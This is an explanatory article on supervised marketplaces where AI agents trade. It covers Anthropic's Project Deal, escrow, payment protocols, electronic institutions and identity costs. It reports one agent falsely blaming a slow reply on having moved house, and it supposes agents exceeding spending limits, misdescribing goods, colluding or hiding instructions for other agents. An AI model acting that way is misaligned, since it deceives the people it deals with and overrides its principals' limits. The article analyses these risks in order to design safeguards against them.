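# Supervised marketplaces for trade between AI agents

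## Why trade between AI agents might need a supervisor

A supervised marketplace is a trading venue whose operator monitors trade, holds funds, settles disputes and penalises traders who break the rules. Large online marketplaces for human buyers and sellers already work roughly this way. The model has drawn new interest because AI agents, which are usually built on a language model, have begun to negotiate, buy and sell for people and organisations, known as their principals. When agents act for both buyer and seller, no person reads the listing, negotiates the price or watches the payment, so something else has to make the checks that people make without thinking. An operator that supervises the agents could do this. Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman proposed such an arrangement in 2002 and called it supervised interaction.

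### One purchase and the ways it can fail

In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), the company let its Claude models do all the trading for its staff. In December 2025, an agent acting for an employee named Rowan advertised for a bicycle of any kind, with up to $100 to spend. The agent for a colleague, Celine, offered a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed some repair, and suggested around $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and the two agents settled on $65.

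Between strangers, that sale could go wrong at several points. The description might be false. Celine's agent volunteered that the bike needed work, but an agent told to get the best price could keep quiet about the latch or invent a recent service. A description could also be false without anyone deciding to lie. In the same experiment, an agent arranging a day out with a dog falsely blamed its slow reply on having just moved house. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a human chatting online, and a similar slip could lead an agent to make a false claim about a bike's brakes.

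Celine might take the money and keep the bike, or Rowan might take the bike and not pay. Either agent might also exceed its instructions. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a meeting of payments specialists, describes a consumer who sets a £200 limit and whose agent finds the product for £202. If the agent buys it, the seller has an order that looks valid and the consumer faces a bill they never agreed to. Even an agent that follows its instructions can make a poor purchase. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

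The last kind of failure gets worse as a transaction involves more software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that an agent may rely on a model from one company, data from another, a wallet from a third and the services of other agents. Checking that the account holder authorised the payment is then no longer enough. Someone also has to establish that every step with economic consequences stayed within what the principal wanted.

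### Hidden quality and who goes first

Two old problems in economics explain why a third party can help. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes the first, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose used bikes are worth between $0 and $200 to their owners, spread evenly, and each bike is worth one and a half times as much to any buyer as to its owner. Every bike ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the bikes apart, so all of them must sell at a single price, p. Owners whose bikes are worth more than p keep them. The remaining bikes are worth p/2 on average to their owners, and therefore 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Someone who pays $100 gets a bike worth $75 to them, on average. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining bikes withdraw them, and the average bike on offer is still worth only 75% of the price to a buyer,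 so nothing sells.

Trade collapses completely here because of the numbers chosen. It would survive if buyers valued bikes at more than twice what owners do. In milder cases, only the sellers of good bikes leave. A third party that inspects goods or penalizes false descriptions gives buyers a reason to believe the owner of a good bike.

The other problem is who performs first. Suppose the bike is worth $50 to Celine and $90 to Rowan, and the price is $65. If Rowan pays first, Celine gains $15 by handing over the bike but $65 by keeping both the bike and the money. If Celine delivers first, Rowan gains $25 by paying but $90 by not paying. Whoever goes second does better by defaulting, so neither is willing to go first, and they miss a sale that would have left them $40 better off in total. Escrow, in which a third party holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions, removes the incentive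 to default. Once the third party has Rowan's $65, Celine gains $15 if she delivers and nothing if she doesn't, so she delivers. Someone must still check that the right bike arrived, and the third party must not keep the deposit for itself.

People can often trade without a supervisor because they deal repeatedly with the same shop, ask around, and can sue. All of these safeguards are weaker when agents trade. A language model can write a detailed, plausible listing with almost no effort, so detail is no longer a sign that the seller knows the goods. Agents are also easy to copy, so a cheat can abandon a ruined name and start again under a new one, which removes most of the reason to protect a name. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* observes that chargeback windows and evidence rules suit commerce at human speed, where there is one clear order to point to, and that there is no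 settled way to reverse a bad payment once agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour. At that speed, a dishonest seller could cheat many buyers before the first complaint arrives.

Agents may not need a special kind of marketplace. Several people at the roundtable saw agent payments as an extension of existing practice and noted that the law had already coped with automated trading in capital markets. Agents may also be better than people at some kinds of checking. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, expects them to be far less likely than people to accept a lookalike web address or a missing tax number. Supervision also takes money and time, so a careful inspection makes no sense for a ten-cent purchase. In Gong's account, agents make it cheaper to search, contract and reconcile accounts but add verification and governance costs, so delegating to them is worthwhile only if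 the total cost falls.

### The parts of a supervised marketplace

An operator needs several distinct powers, and each answers a different weakness in the bicycle sale:

- Rules that software applies to every trader, so that an agent can make an offer, accept it or withdraw it only in ways the venue allows.
- Control over admission, which ties each agent to a person or company that can answer for it.
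- Monitoring of messages and deals, so that the operator has some chance of noticing a false description or an order above the buyer's limit.
- Escrow for the buyer's money, and bonds, which are deposits that a trader loses if found to have broken a rule or made a false claim.
- Reputation scores, which cost a bad seller future customers.
- Fines and suspensions for violations that lost sales don't deter, including collusion between traders.
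- A procedure for disputes, which decides who gets the money when the accounts differ.

The operator of a supervised marketplace has its own interests. It may earn a fee on every sale, including dishonest ones, and traders who dislike its rules can deal elsewhere. The marketplace therefore also needs some check on its operator, and it cannot supervise trades that agents make outside it.

The parts depend on one another. Money in escrow gets stuck if there is no way to settle disputes. Suspending a trader has little effect unless the marketplace also controls admission, because the trader can return a minute later as a new copy.

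### Project Deal

Anthropic's experiment is the best-documented case of AI agents trading real goods on behalf of both buyers and sellers. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where software picked them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol, and could not consult the employees once trading began.

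Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people brought in and exchanged their belongings. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

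In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. So agents can bargain for people well enough that people are content with the result.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both of these markets, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, comparing like items with like, an Opus seller took an estimated $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku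 got $35 for it. The same buyer paid $65 for Celine's folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. However, the agents chose which deals to make, so if Opus also found better trading partners, these estimates overstate the effect of its bargaining.

The principals' bargaining instructions mattered much less. Some asked for a hard negotiator, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Items from sellers who had asked for aggression sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices, and after adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect.

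People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but the sample was also too small to reliably detect a moderate preference for Opus. The near-identical fairness scores are harder to dismiss. Nobody had broken a rule, so there was nothing to punish. But an operator that relies on buyers to report bad treatment may not hear from people who lose money and rate the deal as fair.

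Project Deal provides almost no evidence about supervision, because nobody tried to cheat. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The traders were colleagues who would meet face to face to swap their goods and see one another at work the next day. Non-payment could hardly arise, since the company settled everyone's balance afterwards with a gift card, adding or subtracting the value of what they had traded. In effect, Anthropic excluded outsiders, kept all the bargaining in channels it controlled and held the money. These are three of an operator's main powers, but the experiment tested only bargaining and none of these powers.

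### What the payment protocols do

Outside the laboratory, much of the work on agent trade has gone into payment. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, describes four main standards:

- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, lets a seller verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, through signed records that could later serve as evidence in a dispute.
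- ACP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can buy within a conversation.
- x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, makes payment part of a web request: the server replies with a price, the buyer's software sends back a signed authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain.
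- MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines. As Dune's *Market Data Feeds* explains, an agent can authorise a spending limit once and then stream tiny payments against it.

These standards move money or record permission to move it, but they don't check that the goods are as described. An x402 buyer signs the payment before seeing what it has bought, which settles the question of who goes first in the seller's favour. That is tolerable when a failed purchase costs a few cents, but less so when an agent repeats the purchase all night.

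### How much agents buy at ordinary stores

Most of the agent commerce in the news has an agent on only one side. A shopper's agent visits an ordinary online store owned by a company with a returns policy and a card processor. The first large measurements of this trade came from the 2026 holiday season, and they vary considerably depending on what is counted.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier. But shoppers who arrive through a chatbot usually still check out themselves. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

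Agents themselves placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, or 0.016%, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the share about 25 times higher, at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, citing the fraud-prevention company Forter. Those two percentages seem inconsistent with Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, 0.4% of orders should make up roughly 0.9% of the value. The lower estimate looks safer, though both put agents' share well under 1% of orders.

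Growth from that tiny base has been very fast. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders over the holiday shopping days as in the 2025 peak season. In the last full week of November, more than half of these orders came from Muse, an agent that Meta released only in September. Birch reports that 10 million Americans downloaded it in 40 days.

Muse also changed how agents buy. It fills in the store's own web forms as a person would, while ChatGPT's main shopping service pays through ACP. On Forter's network, agents placed 15% of their orders through store pages in early September and 80% by late November, so the protocols have lost share, at least for now. Forter still attributes 18% of late-November agent orders to ChatGPT buying through ACP, even though OpenAI had withdrawn its instant checkout pilot by June, according to the roundtable notes.

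### How much agents buy from other software

The reported figures for software-to-software payments are far larger. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced a similar number of payments one by one. The published counts cover different blockchains and exclude different amounts of suspicious activity.

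| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | To 21 April 2026, without identified sham and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | not given |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

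Even the largest of these sums is small. Adobe estimates that American consumers spent about $17.5 million a minute at the Cyber Monday evening peak, enough to match x402's entire recorded value in three minutes. If the two counts for Base measure the same thing, they suggest that growth there nearly stopped after June, which would fit the roundtable's remark that x402 volumes had tapered off.

Most of the payments on Base aren't trade. Facilitators cover the blockchain fees, so a trader can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues traced where the money in each wallet came from and where it went afterwards. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a completely closed loop. Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments, about 27 million, and stopped within two seconds of one another. Another 64% of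 the payments passed between wallets in the same linked group. In the largest such case, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which sent 98% of what it received back to the original funder. Some of these internal payments may be bookkeeping by a legitimate service that manages wallets for its customers, but they still aren't sales between independent parties.

The remaining 15% of payments reached somebody outside the payer's group. The study's data only narrow the value of independent trade to between about $188,000, the amount shown to have reached a service advertised in the protocol's catalogue, and $20.3 million. Hodge instead discarded self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then tested which of the remaining payers behaved like agents. Those that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to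 $1.9 million. The test treats varied spending as a sign of an agent, so it would miss an agent that buys the same thing from one supplier every day.

Even a genuine x402 payment usually involves at most one agent. The seller is typically a metered service that charges a fixed price and does not negotiate. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known data site, counts 413,569 jobs that one agent did for another on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents since records began. Those jobs run on a protocol called ACP, which is different from the OpenAI and Stripe protocol with the same initials. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job cost about $2.40. Because there is so little trade of this kind to study, most of the evidence on whether an operator could govern it has to come from human marketplaces, older research on software agents and experiments.

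## Electronic institutions: marketplaces whose rules are enforced by software

The agents in Project Deal could write whatever they liked to one another. Around 2000, researchers designing markets for software agents instead fixed in advance what each trader could say, when it could say it and what it would then have to do. They built software that applied these rules to every trader, and called such a venue an electronic institution. The traders were far simpler programs than today's language models, but the designers already assumed that strangers would write the programs and that some would try to cheat.

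### Supervised interaction

Kollingbaum and Norman, in *Supervised Interaction*, start with a single contract between a customer, a supplier and an operator they both trust, called the authority. The customer commits to pay and the supplier commits to deliver. The operator monitors both, and the contract lists how it will respond if either fails. Responsibility falls on the organisations behind the agents, not on the agents themselves. The operator's power to punish likewise depends on the organisation that runs it and on a legal system that backs its decisions.

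The operator supplies a template for these contracts, because Kollingbaum and Norman thought that drafting a complete business contract was too complex for software and that legal experts should do it. The template sets out a whole procedure and leaves blanks for details such as the goods, price, quality and delivery date. The agents negotiate only what goes in the blanks.

The rules in a contract are called norms. An obligation states what a party must do, a permission states what it may do, and a sanction states what the operator may do when a party breaks an obligation. A prohibition is written as an obligation not to do something. Every norm has a name, an activity, a condition that activates it and a condition that ends it. The activity can be an action, such as transferring a deposit, or a result, such as the customer having the goods. A supplier that owes a result may hire someone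 else to achieve it, but remains responsible if they fail. Kollingbaum and Norman want at least one sanction for every obligation, because agents would otherwise have no reason to meet the obligation. Sanctions override other norms, so they can remove a permission that the contract gave earlier.

A deal begins with registration, in which the agents find each other and sign an agreement in principle that names the customer, the supplier, the operator, the template and the method of bargaining. Their choice of template also determines how closely the operator will supervise them. The operator can charge a fee for its service or turn the job down, and traders can compare its reputation with that of rival operators. During negotiation, the agents fill in the template's blanks and lodge the finished contract with the operator. During execution, they carry out the contract while the operator watches.

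### A late delivery

Kollingbaum and Norman illustrate this with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a supplier who delivers. It suits traders who don't trust each other but do trust the bank, which acts as the operator. Suppose a shop orders ten bicycles for $2,000, due by noon on Friday. The deal should go like this:

1. The shop deposits $2,000 with the bank.
2. The bank gives the shop a letter of credit.
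3. The bank tells the supplier about the letter.
4. The supplier delivers the bicycles to the shop.
5. The shop gives the letter to the supplier.
6. The supplier sends the letter to the bank.
7. The bank pays the supplier.

Kollingbaum and Norman write out four of the norms in their contract language. In plain words, they are:

| Norm | Activity | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The customer asks the bank for an account | The contract begins | The bank grants the account |
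| Permission | The bank provides the account | The request arrives | The bank grants the account |
| Obligation | The customer transfers the deposit | The bank grants the account | The deposit arrives |
| Sanction | The bank withholds the deposit from the supplier | The deadline passes without delivery | The goods arrive before the deadline |

If the bicycles arrive the following Monday, the first three norms have already ended. The sanction became active at noon on Friday, so the bank may withhold the $2,000. A delivery on Thursday would have ended the sanction before it took effect, but Monday's delivery can't end it because the goods still didn't arrive before Friday noon. Read literally, these norms mean that the shop has ten bicycles, the bank keeps the money and the supplier gets nothing.

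A usable template would need more norms, such as a refund to the shop if nothing arrives and a modest deduction for each day of delay. The parties can also renegotiate the deadline or the penalty, but a shop that already has the bicycles has little reason to agree.

The seven steps are also risky for a supplier who delivers on time. After step 4, the shop has the bicycles and the letter, and if it keeps the letter, the bank doesn't pay. Banks in international trade usually avoid this problem by paying when the supplier presents shipping documents. The template could instead oblige the shop to hand over the letter, and let the bank pay without it if the shop refuses.

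However complete the norms are, someone has to tell the software when the bicycles arrived. The contract language only provides a place for that fact. If the shop falsely reports that Friday morning's delivery came on Monday, the bank will follow the contract and withhold an honest supplier's money.

*Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, Lopes Cardoso's (2010) doctoral thesis at the University of Porto, handles lateness more flexibly. Each obligation is owed by one party to another and has a flexible time window. A missed deadline is a state that agents can reason about, and the party who is owed the goods helps with the monitoring. A shop could therefore accept bicycles on Monday if it can still sell them. The thesis also places each contract within a hierarchy of background norms, which apply unless the contract overrides them. A background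 norm could require the refund that the short template leaves out, much as contract law fills gaps in a brief written agreement.

Lopes Cardoso built a prototype that monitors such contracts, and also simulated an operator that adjusts its fines to deter breaches without making agents unwilling to sign contracts. Lower fines were enough in the simulation when agents cared more about others, which is not surprising, since Lopes Cardoso gave them that trait.

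### A fish market written as software

Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and their colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona wrote rules for a whole venue in which many traders come and go. Their standard example was the fish auction in Mediterranean ports. The auctioneer offers a set of boxes, called a lot, and the price falls four times a second until a buyer bids or the price reaches a minimum. The winner can take all or some of the boxes, and any left over go into the next round.

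*Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) observes that a raised hand in an auction house means only that the buyer accepts the price. Anything else a buyer does counts as silence. An electronic institution makes actions equally clear by treating each one as a message with a fixed form. Each message has a type (such as a request or a promise), a sender, a recipient, a time and content. The content can refer only to things in the institution's ontology, a list of everything the institution recognizes, such as lots, prices and buyers.

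Every agent takes a role. Outside agents can take roles such as buyer, but only the institution's own software can take staff roles such as auctioneer. The designer can also bar agents from holding two conflicting roles at once.

Agents interact in scenes according to their roles. A scene is one activity, such as an auction round, which the designer draws as a graph. The points are the activity's possible states, and the arrows are the messages or timeouts that move the activity from one state to the next. If no arrow leaving the current state matches a message, the software rejects the message. An arrow can also carry a condition, such as the rule that each bid in a rising-price auction must exceed the previous one. Researchers have recently revived this way of writing rules, now called governance graphs, to limit collusion between language-model agents.

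A larger graph connects the scenes and shows which roles can move between them. In the fish market, a buyer's agent must pass one admission scene to enter the federation of markets, then another for each auction house before it can bid there. A message in one scene can also create an obligation to send a message in another. For example, a buyer that accepts an offer must then pay.

The designer draws all this in a program called ISLANDER, which checks the design before any trader sees it. ISLANDER confirms that every element the rules mention exists, that each scene can reach an end, that agents can always get to the exit, and that they can reach the scenes where they must fulfil their obligations. If a designer required buyers to pay in a settlement scene but drew no path to it from the auction, ISLANDER would report an error. It wouldn't detect a bad rule that works as written, such as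 an auction rule that lets three buyers gain by taking turns not bidding.

### How a governor handles a message

A second program, AMELI, runs the finished design. Traders inside the institution never contact one another directly (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, *AMELI*, 2004). When a trader is admitted, the institution connects it to a governor, a piece of the institution's own software that carries all the trader's messages.

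A buyer's agent bids by sending a message to its governor. The governor rejects badly formed messages and forwards the rest to a scene manager, which checks the bid against the current state of the auction, the buyer's role and any conditions. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the auction and sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which deliver it. If the bid is invalid, no one receives it, and the buyer's governor reports the failure. In a demonstration, a buyer named BIGWire tried to order zero units at €18, and the scene manager rejected the bid.

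The governor also keeps a list of what its trader owes. Accepting an offer adds a payment to the list, and sending the message that makes the payment removes it. But the governor can only block messages, not force a trader to send one. If a buyer does nothing after winning, the debt stays on the list and the seller isn't paid. The designer has to ensure payment in some other way, for instance by collecting the money in advance.

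AMELI lets any program take part if it can open a connection and follow the message format, regardless of how the program works inside or what its owner's motives are. Loading a new file changes the market's rules. A companion tool records everything that traders send, including the messages AMELI rejects, so an operator can see which traders keep trying to break the rules.

### Blocking a violation or punishing it

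AMELI's refusals are an example of regimentation, which makes violations impossible. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves violations possible and punishes whoever commits them.

*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes a real system of each type. MASFIT, a market in which software agents buy fish, relies on regimentation. It accepts only valid messages at valid moments and holds buyers to what they have said. Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, relies much more on enforcement. Its software applies deadlines and keeps bids secret until the award, but the law behind it leaves room for interpretation. Compranet therefore publishes information that lets suppliers and buyers check one another, and a central authority audits contracts, settles disagreements about the rules and imposes penalties.

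The choice matters even for a simple rule, such as one that forbids a buyer from committing to more than it can pay. Suppose a buyer has deposited a guarantee of €1,000 and wants one lot of fish, which should cost about €600. Similar lots are about to go on sale in two ports, so the buyer's agent places an order in both.

To regiment the rule, the operator adds up the buyer's outstanding orders and blocks any order that would take the total above €1,000. It accepts the first order but blocks the second, because winning both lots would cost €1,200. This prevents unpaid bills, but an honest buyer can't compete in the second port, even if its agent would have cancelled that order after winning in the first. To bid in both, the buyer must set aside another €200.

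The operator can enforce the rule by accepting both orders and acting only if the buyer can't pay. Usually the buyer wins at most one lot, and accepting both orders does no harm. If it wins both and can't pay, the operator has to notice, recover the missing €200 and fine the buyer enough to deter others. Until the operator recovers the money, the seller or the auction house bears the loss.

The case for regimentation is stronger when agents are fast and easily copied. A check that runs before each order works however many orders an agent places, whereas an agent could place thousands of orders before an operator punished it for one. The software also refuses an unfunded order from a new copy just as it would from the original, but a fine does little to deter a copy that its owner can delete.

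However, regimentation works only for rules that software can test before an action takes effect. A program can check an order against a deposit, but it can't detect from a message whether two bidders have secretly agreed not to compete. Rigid rules also don't allow sensible exceptions, and a mistake in the code affects every trader. A fast agent can search for such mistakes by trial and error, and AMELI's explanations of why messages failed would help it.

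Most markets will need contracts and guarantees as well as software. MASFIT relies on all three. Under the arrangement Noriega describes, the auction house pays the seller for every lot sold, and if the buyer defaults, the house draws on a credit line or escrow that the buyer set up on joining. This lets the house collect the money without the buyer's cooperation, which the software can't compel.

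### What the researchers deployed

The fish market was eventually tried in real auctions. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes a pilot with European Union funding that connected software buyers to two auction houses on the Catalan coast, in Tarragona and Vilanova. People in the hall kept bidding as before, and the agents received the same information and competed against them. Because the price fell so quickly, each buyer's agent sent a price limit to a staff agent on the auction house's computers, and the staff agent bid when the price reached that limit.

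In one run, three agents set limits of €12.50, €12 and €10 for a lot of sardines. The price came down to €12.40, the first quote below the highest limit. The agent with that limit won and got three of the four boxes its owner wanted.

In 2004, Cuni and colleagues wrote that MASFIT was entering commercial use. Two years later, Noriega described a working system that was still in user testing, with commercial deployment waiting for the auction equipment supplier to choose a business model. The documented use of MASFIT is therefore a pilot with two auction houses, and there is no sign that it enforced the rules of a large agent market.

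A related project ran in more places but supervised its agents less. *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) reports that the project's agents were operating in ten hotels with 2,040 rooms. The agents followed set procedures to connect hotel staff and other users to databases and business rules. The system was a step towards an electronic institution, but it did not control what agents said to one another, which is a governor's main function.

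Compranet was by far the most important of these systems. The Mexican government began to introduce it in 1996, and it was widely used because the law required all federal ministries and large state companies, such as the oil company Pemex, to buy through it. People and organisations did the trading, and no software agents took part in running the system, but Noriega still counts it as an electronic institution. Suppliers did use agents to find suitable contracts, and officials used them to look for misconduct.

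These deployments show that software can run a strict procedure for real buyers and sellers. None has a reported test against large numbers of unfamiliar agents trying to cheat, so they are weak evidence of how well a governor would withstand cheating today.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The governor itself is easy to adapt to agents built on language models. These models can already fill in structured requests when they use outside software, and a program can check a request without knowing what produced it. *Sistemes Multiagent amb MCP* (Puertas i Prats, 2026), a lecture at the University of Barcelona, uses a fish auction as the case study for such agents and connects them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets models use outside tools and data. If a principal gives the operator a limit of £200, a governor can block the £202 order whatever the agent's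 reasons for placing it.

A fixed vocabulary also protects traders from one another. A fish-buying agent whose only possible message is a bid can't flatter a seller, invent a rival offer or threaten a bad review. It also can't hide instructions meant for another agent's language model. An operator that allows free text has to deal with these tactics in other ways.

Free text often makes a deal possible. Sardines are sold in boxes with a species and a weight, so a short vocabulary covers most of what a buyer needs to know. But the sale of Celine's bike in Project Deal depended partly on its latch, and no designer would have included that in an ontology. With a fixed vocabulary, either somebody has to keep adding words or traders have to leave out details that affect the price.

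A larger vocabulary wouldn't make messages true. "Serviced in March" can be a valid entry for a bike that nobody has ever serviced. Two of the Barcelona researchers and a colleague discuss this problem in *Trust and Reputation* (Joseph, Sierra and Giunchiglia, 2007), where they consider an open network of agents that take roles in electronic institutions. They acknowledge that an agent may lie about what it can do and that they have no other way to check, so they use scores based on past behaviour. They also warn that agents may break their commitments even when the contract includes penalties. Language models worsen this weakness by making convincing lies easier to produce.

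The fish market largely avoided the problem because the fish passed through the auction house. A member of staff registered each lot, and the house had equipment for weighing and labelling fish. The software could therefore treat a record of three boxes of sardines as fact. The operator of a market for used bikes never sees the bikes, so its software has to rely on what the seller reports.

Some digital goods are easier to check because software can confirm that a file arrived or that a program passes an agreed test. An operator could treat those facts much as the auction house treated its boxes. The operator would still struggle to detect invented findings in a market research report that has the right length and format.

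An electronic institution also does not control what happens outside it, and Arcos and colleagues state explicitly that it disregards agreements and misconduct elsewhere. That was a reasonable limit for simple bidding programs with few other ways to communicate. But agents that can send email could agree on a price in advance and then make only valid bids in the auction.

### Structured commitments around free-text bargaining

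Kollingbaum and Norman leave the method of negotiation open, from accepting a catalogue price to exchanging arguments, and require structure only in the resulting contract. An operator could therefore let two language-model agents bargain in ordinary English and then have them sign a form that software can read.

For Celine's bicycle, the form might state that the price is $65, that delivery is due by Friday, that the brakes work and the latch is faulty, and that Rowan has a day to inspect the bike and return it if any of this is wrong. The operator could regiment part of this agreement by refusing a price above Rowan's limit and by holding his money until the inspection period ends. It would have to enforce the claim about the brakes instead, since software can't test them. The signed records in Google's AP2 protocol already cover part of the buyer's side.

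The form also gives agents a reason to turn vague claims into definite ones. If the seller's agent writes in the chat that the bike "rides like new", the buyer's agent can ask it to state on the form that the brakes and gears work. A refusal would give the buyer's agent reason to doubt that they do. The wording of the chat would then matter less, because a claim the seller won't put on the form shouldn't raise the price.

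Someone still has to write a suitable form for each type of goods. Kollingbaum and Norman gave that job to legal experts, which is expensive for a market that sells many types of goods. A language model could now draft the forms, and a tool like ISLANDER could check that the parties can do what a draft requires. A person would still need to look for terms that are workable but unfair.

It is harder to decide what to do when the chat and the form disagree. Suppose the seller's agent promises a spare tyre in the chat, and the buyer's agent forgets to add it to the form. If only the form counts, a dishonest seller can make attractive promises in the chat and hope that weaker agents fail to write them down. If the chat counts too, the operator has to interpret pages of free text, which the fixed vocabulary was meant to avoid. For a $65 bicycle, it is probably better to count only the form and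 have the software remind both agents of this before they sign. A buyer spending $65,000 would have good reason to want the chat to count too, and could afford to pay someone to read it.

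## Identity and admission: tying each agent to someone who can be held responsible

A signed form for Celine's bicycle protects Rowan only if someone can be held responsible for the signature. Sanctions take away things such as money or access to the market, and a trader who can start again under a new name has much less to lose. An operator therefore needs to know whom it is admitting, or at least make it hard for sanctioned traders to return.

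### Why free names are costly

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when people can change their names online for free. Traders meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Traders can see the full history of any name they meet. After each round, some traders leave and newcomers replace them.

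Traders with permanent names can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. But if new names are free, a cheat comes back as a newcomer and everyone cooperates with it again. Traders could instead agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheats, but then one malicious trader or one typing error would end all trade.

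A sturdier arrangement has newcomers cooperate with established traders, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of traders are new each round, and a trader that cheats gains an extra 1. If established traders always cheated newcomers, a cheater that returned under a new name would have a 90% chance of meeting an established trader and losing 2. It would also give up a 10% chance of gaining 1 by cheating a newcomer itself. Its expected loss would be 1.9, or 1.71 after allowing for the 10% chance that it would have left the market anyway. Established traders therefore have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time for the expected loss from returning to match the gain from cheating.

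This arrangement wastes about 5% of the possible gains from trade, or 14% if a quarter of traders are new each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better as long as traders can freely take new names.

Dues take milder forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and card collectors who expected the trader without a reputation to send first. TikTok Shop puts new sellers on probation and limits their daily orders and product uploads, according to MediaPost's *The Ins And Outs Of Brand IP Security, According To TikTok Shop* (2025).

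Dues for newcomers would work badly if each agent counted as a separate trader, because a principal who starts a new agent for every task would always be a newcomer, however honest. Attaching the trading record to the principal makes more sense, since each new agent then inherits both the good and the bad parts of it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a bicycle seller makes $15 on an honest sale and $50 more by taking the money and keeping the bike. If it cheats, the operator closes its account. Buyers pay any new seller $10 less for each of its first three bikes, and only after delivery, so a new account can't cheat straight away. Cheating pays when:

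one-time gain > cost of a new identity + trade lost while buyers distrust newcomers

If accounts are free, a seller that cheats and starts again gains $50 and loses $30, so it comes out $20 ahead each time. Charging $25 for a new account raises the loss to $55, which leaves the seller $5 worse off for cheating.

However, an honest newcomer pays the same $55. It makes only $5 on each of its first three bikes, so it has to sell four to recover the $25 fee. Celine, who has one old bike to sell, would stay away. Friedman and Resnick likewise object that an entry fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats keeps out poorer traders. A refundable bond is easier on honest traders, but someone has to decide who forfeits it, which the operator of a supervised marketplace can do.

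Software agents can gain more from cheating than people can, and they can create new accounts more easily. A fast agent could collect $6,500 by selling the same bike to 100 buyers before the first complaint arrives, and any fee Celine would pay is too small to deter that. Long registration forms put people off because they are tedious, but a language model can fill in a thousand of them. It can also run a thousand accounts through probation at once, so it waits no longer than it would for one.

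An operator can limit how much an account could gain by cheating. It could allow a new account only one undelivered order at a time and raise the limit as deliveries arrive safely. This keeps the possible gain roughly in line with what the account is worth to its owner. However, an honest seller with 100 bikes in stock would also have to start slowly.

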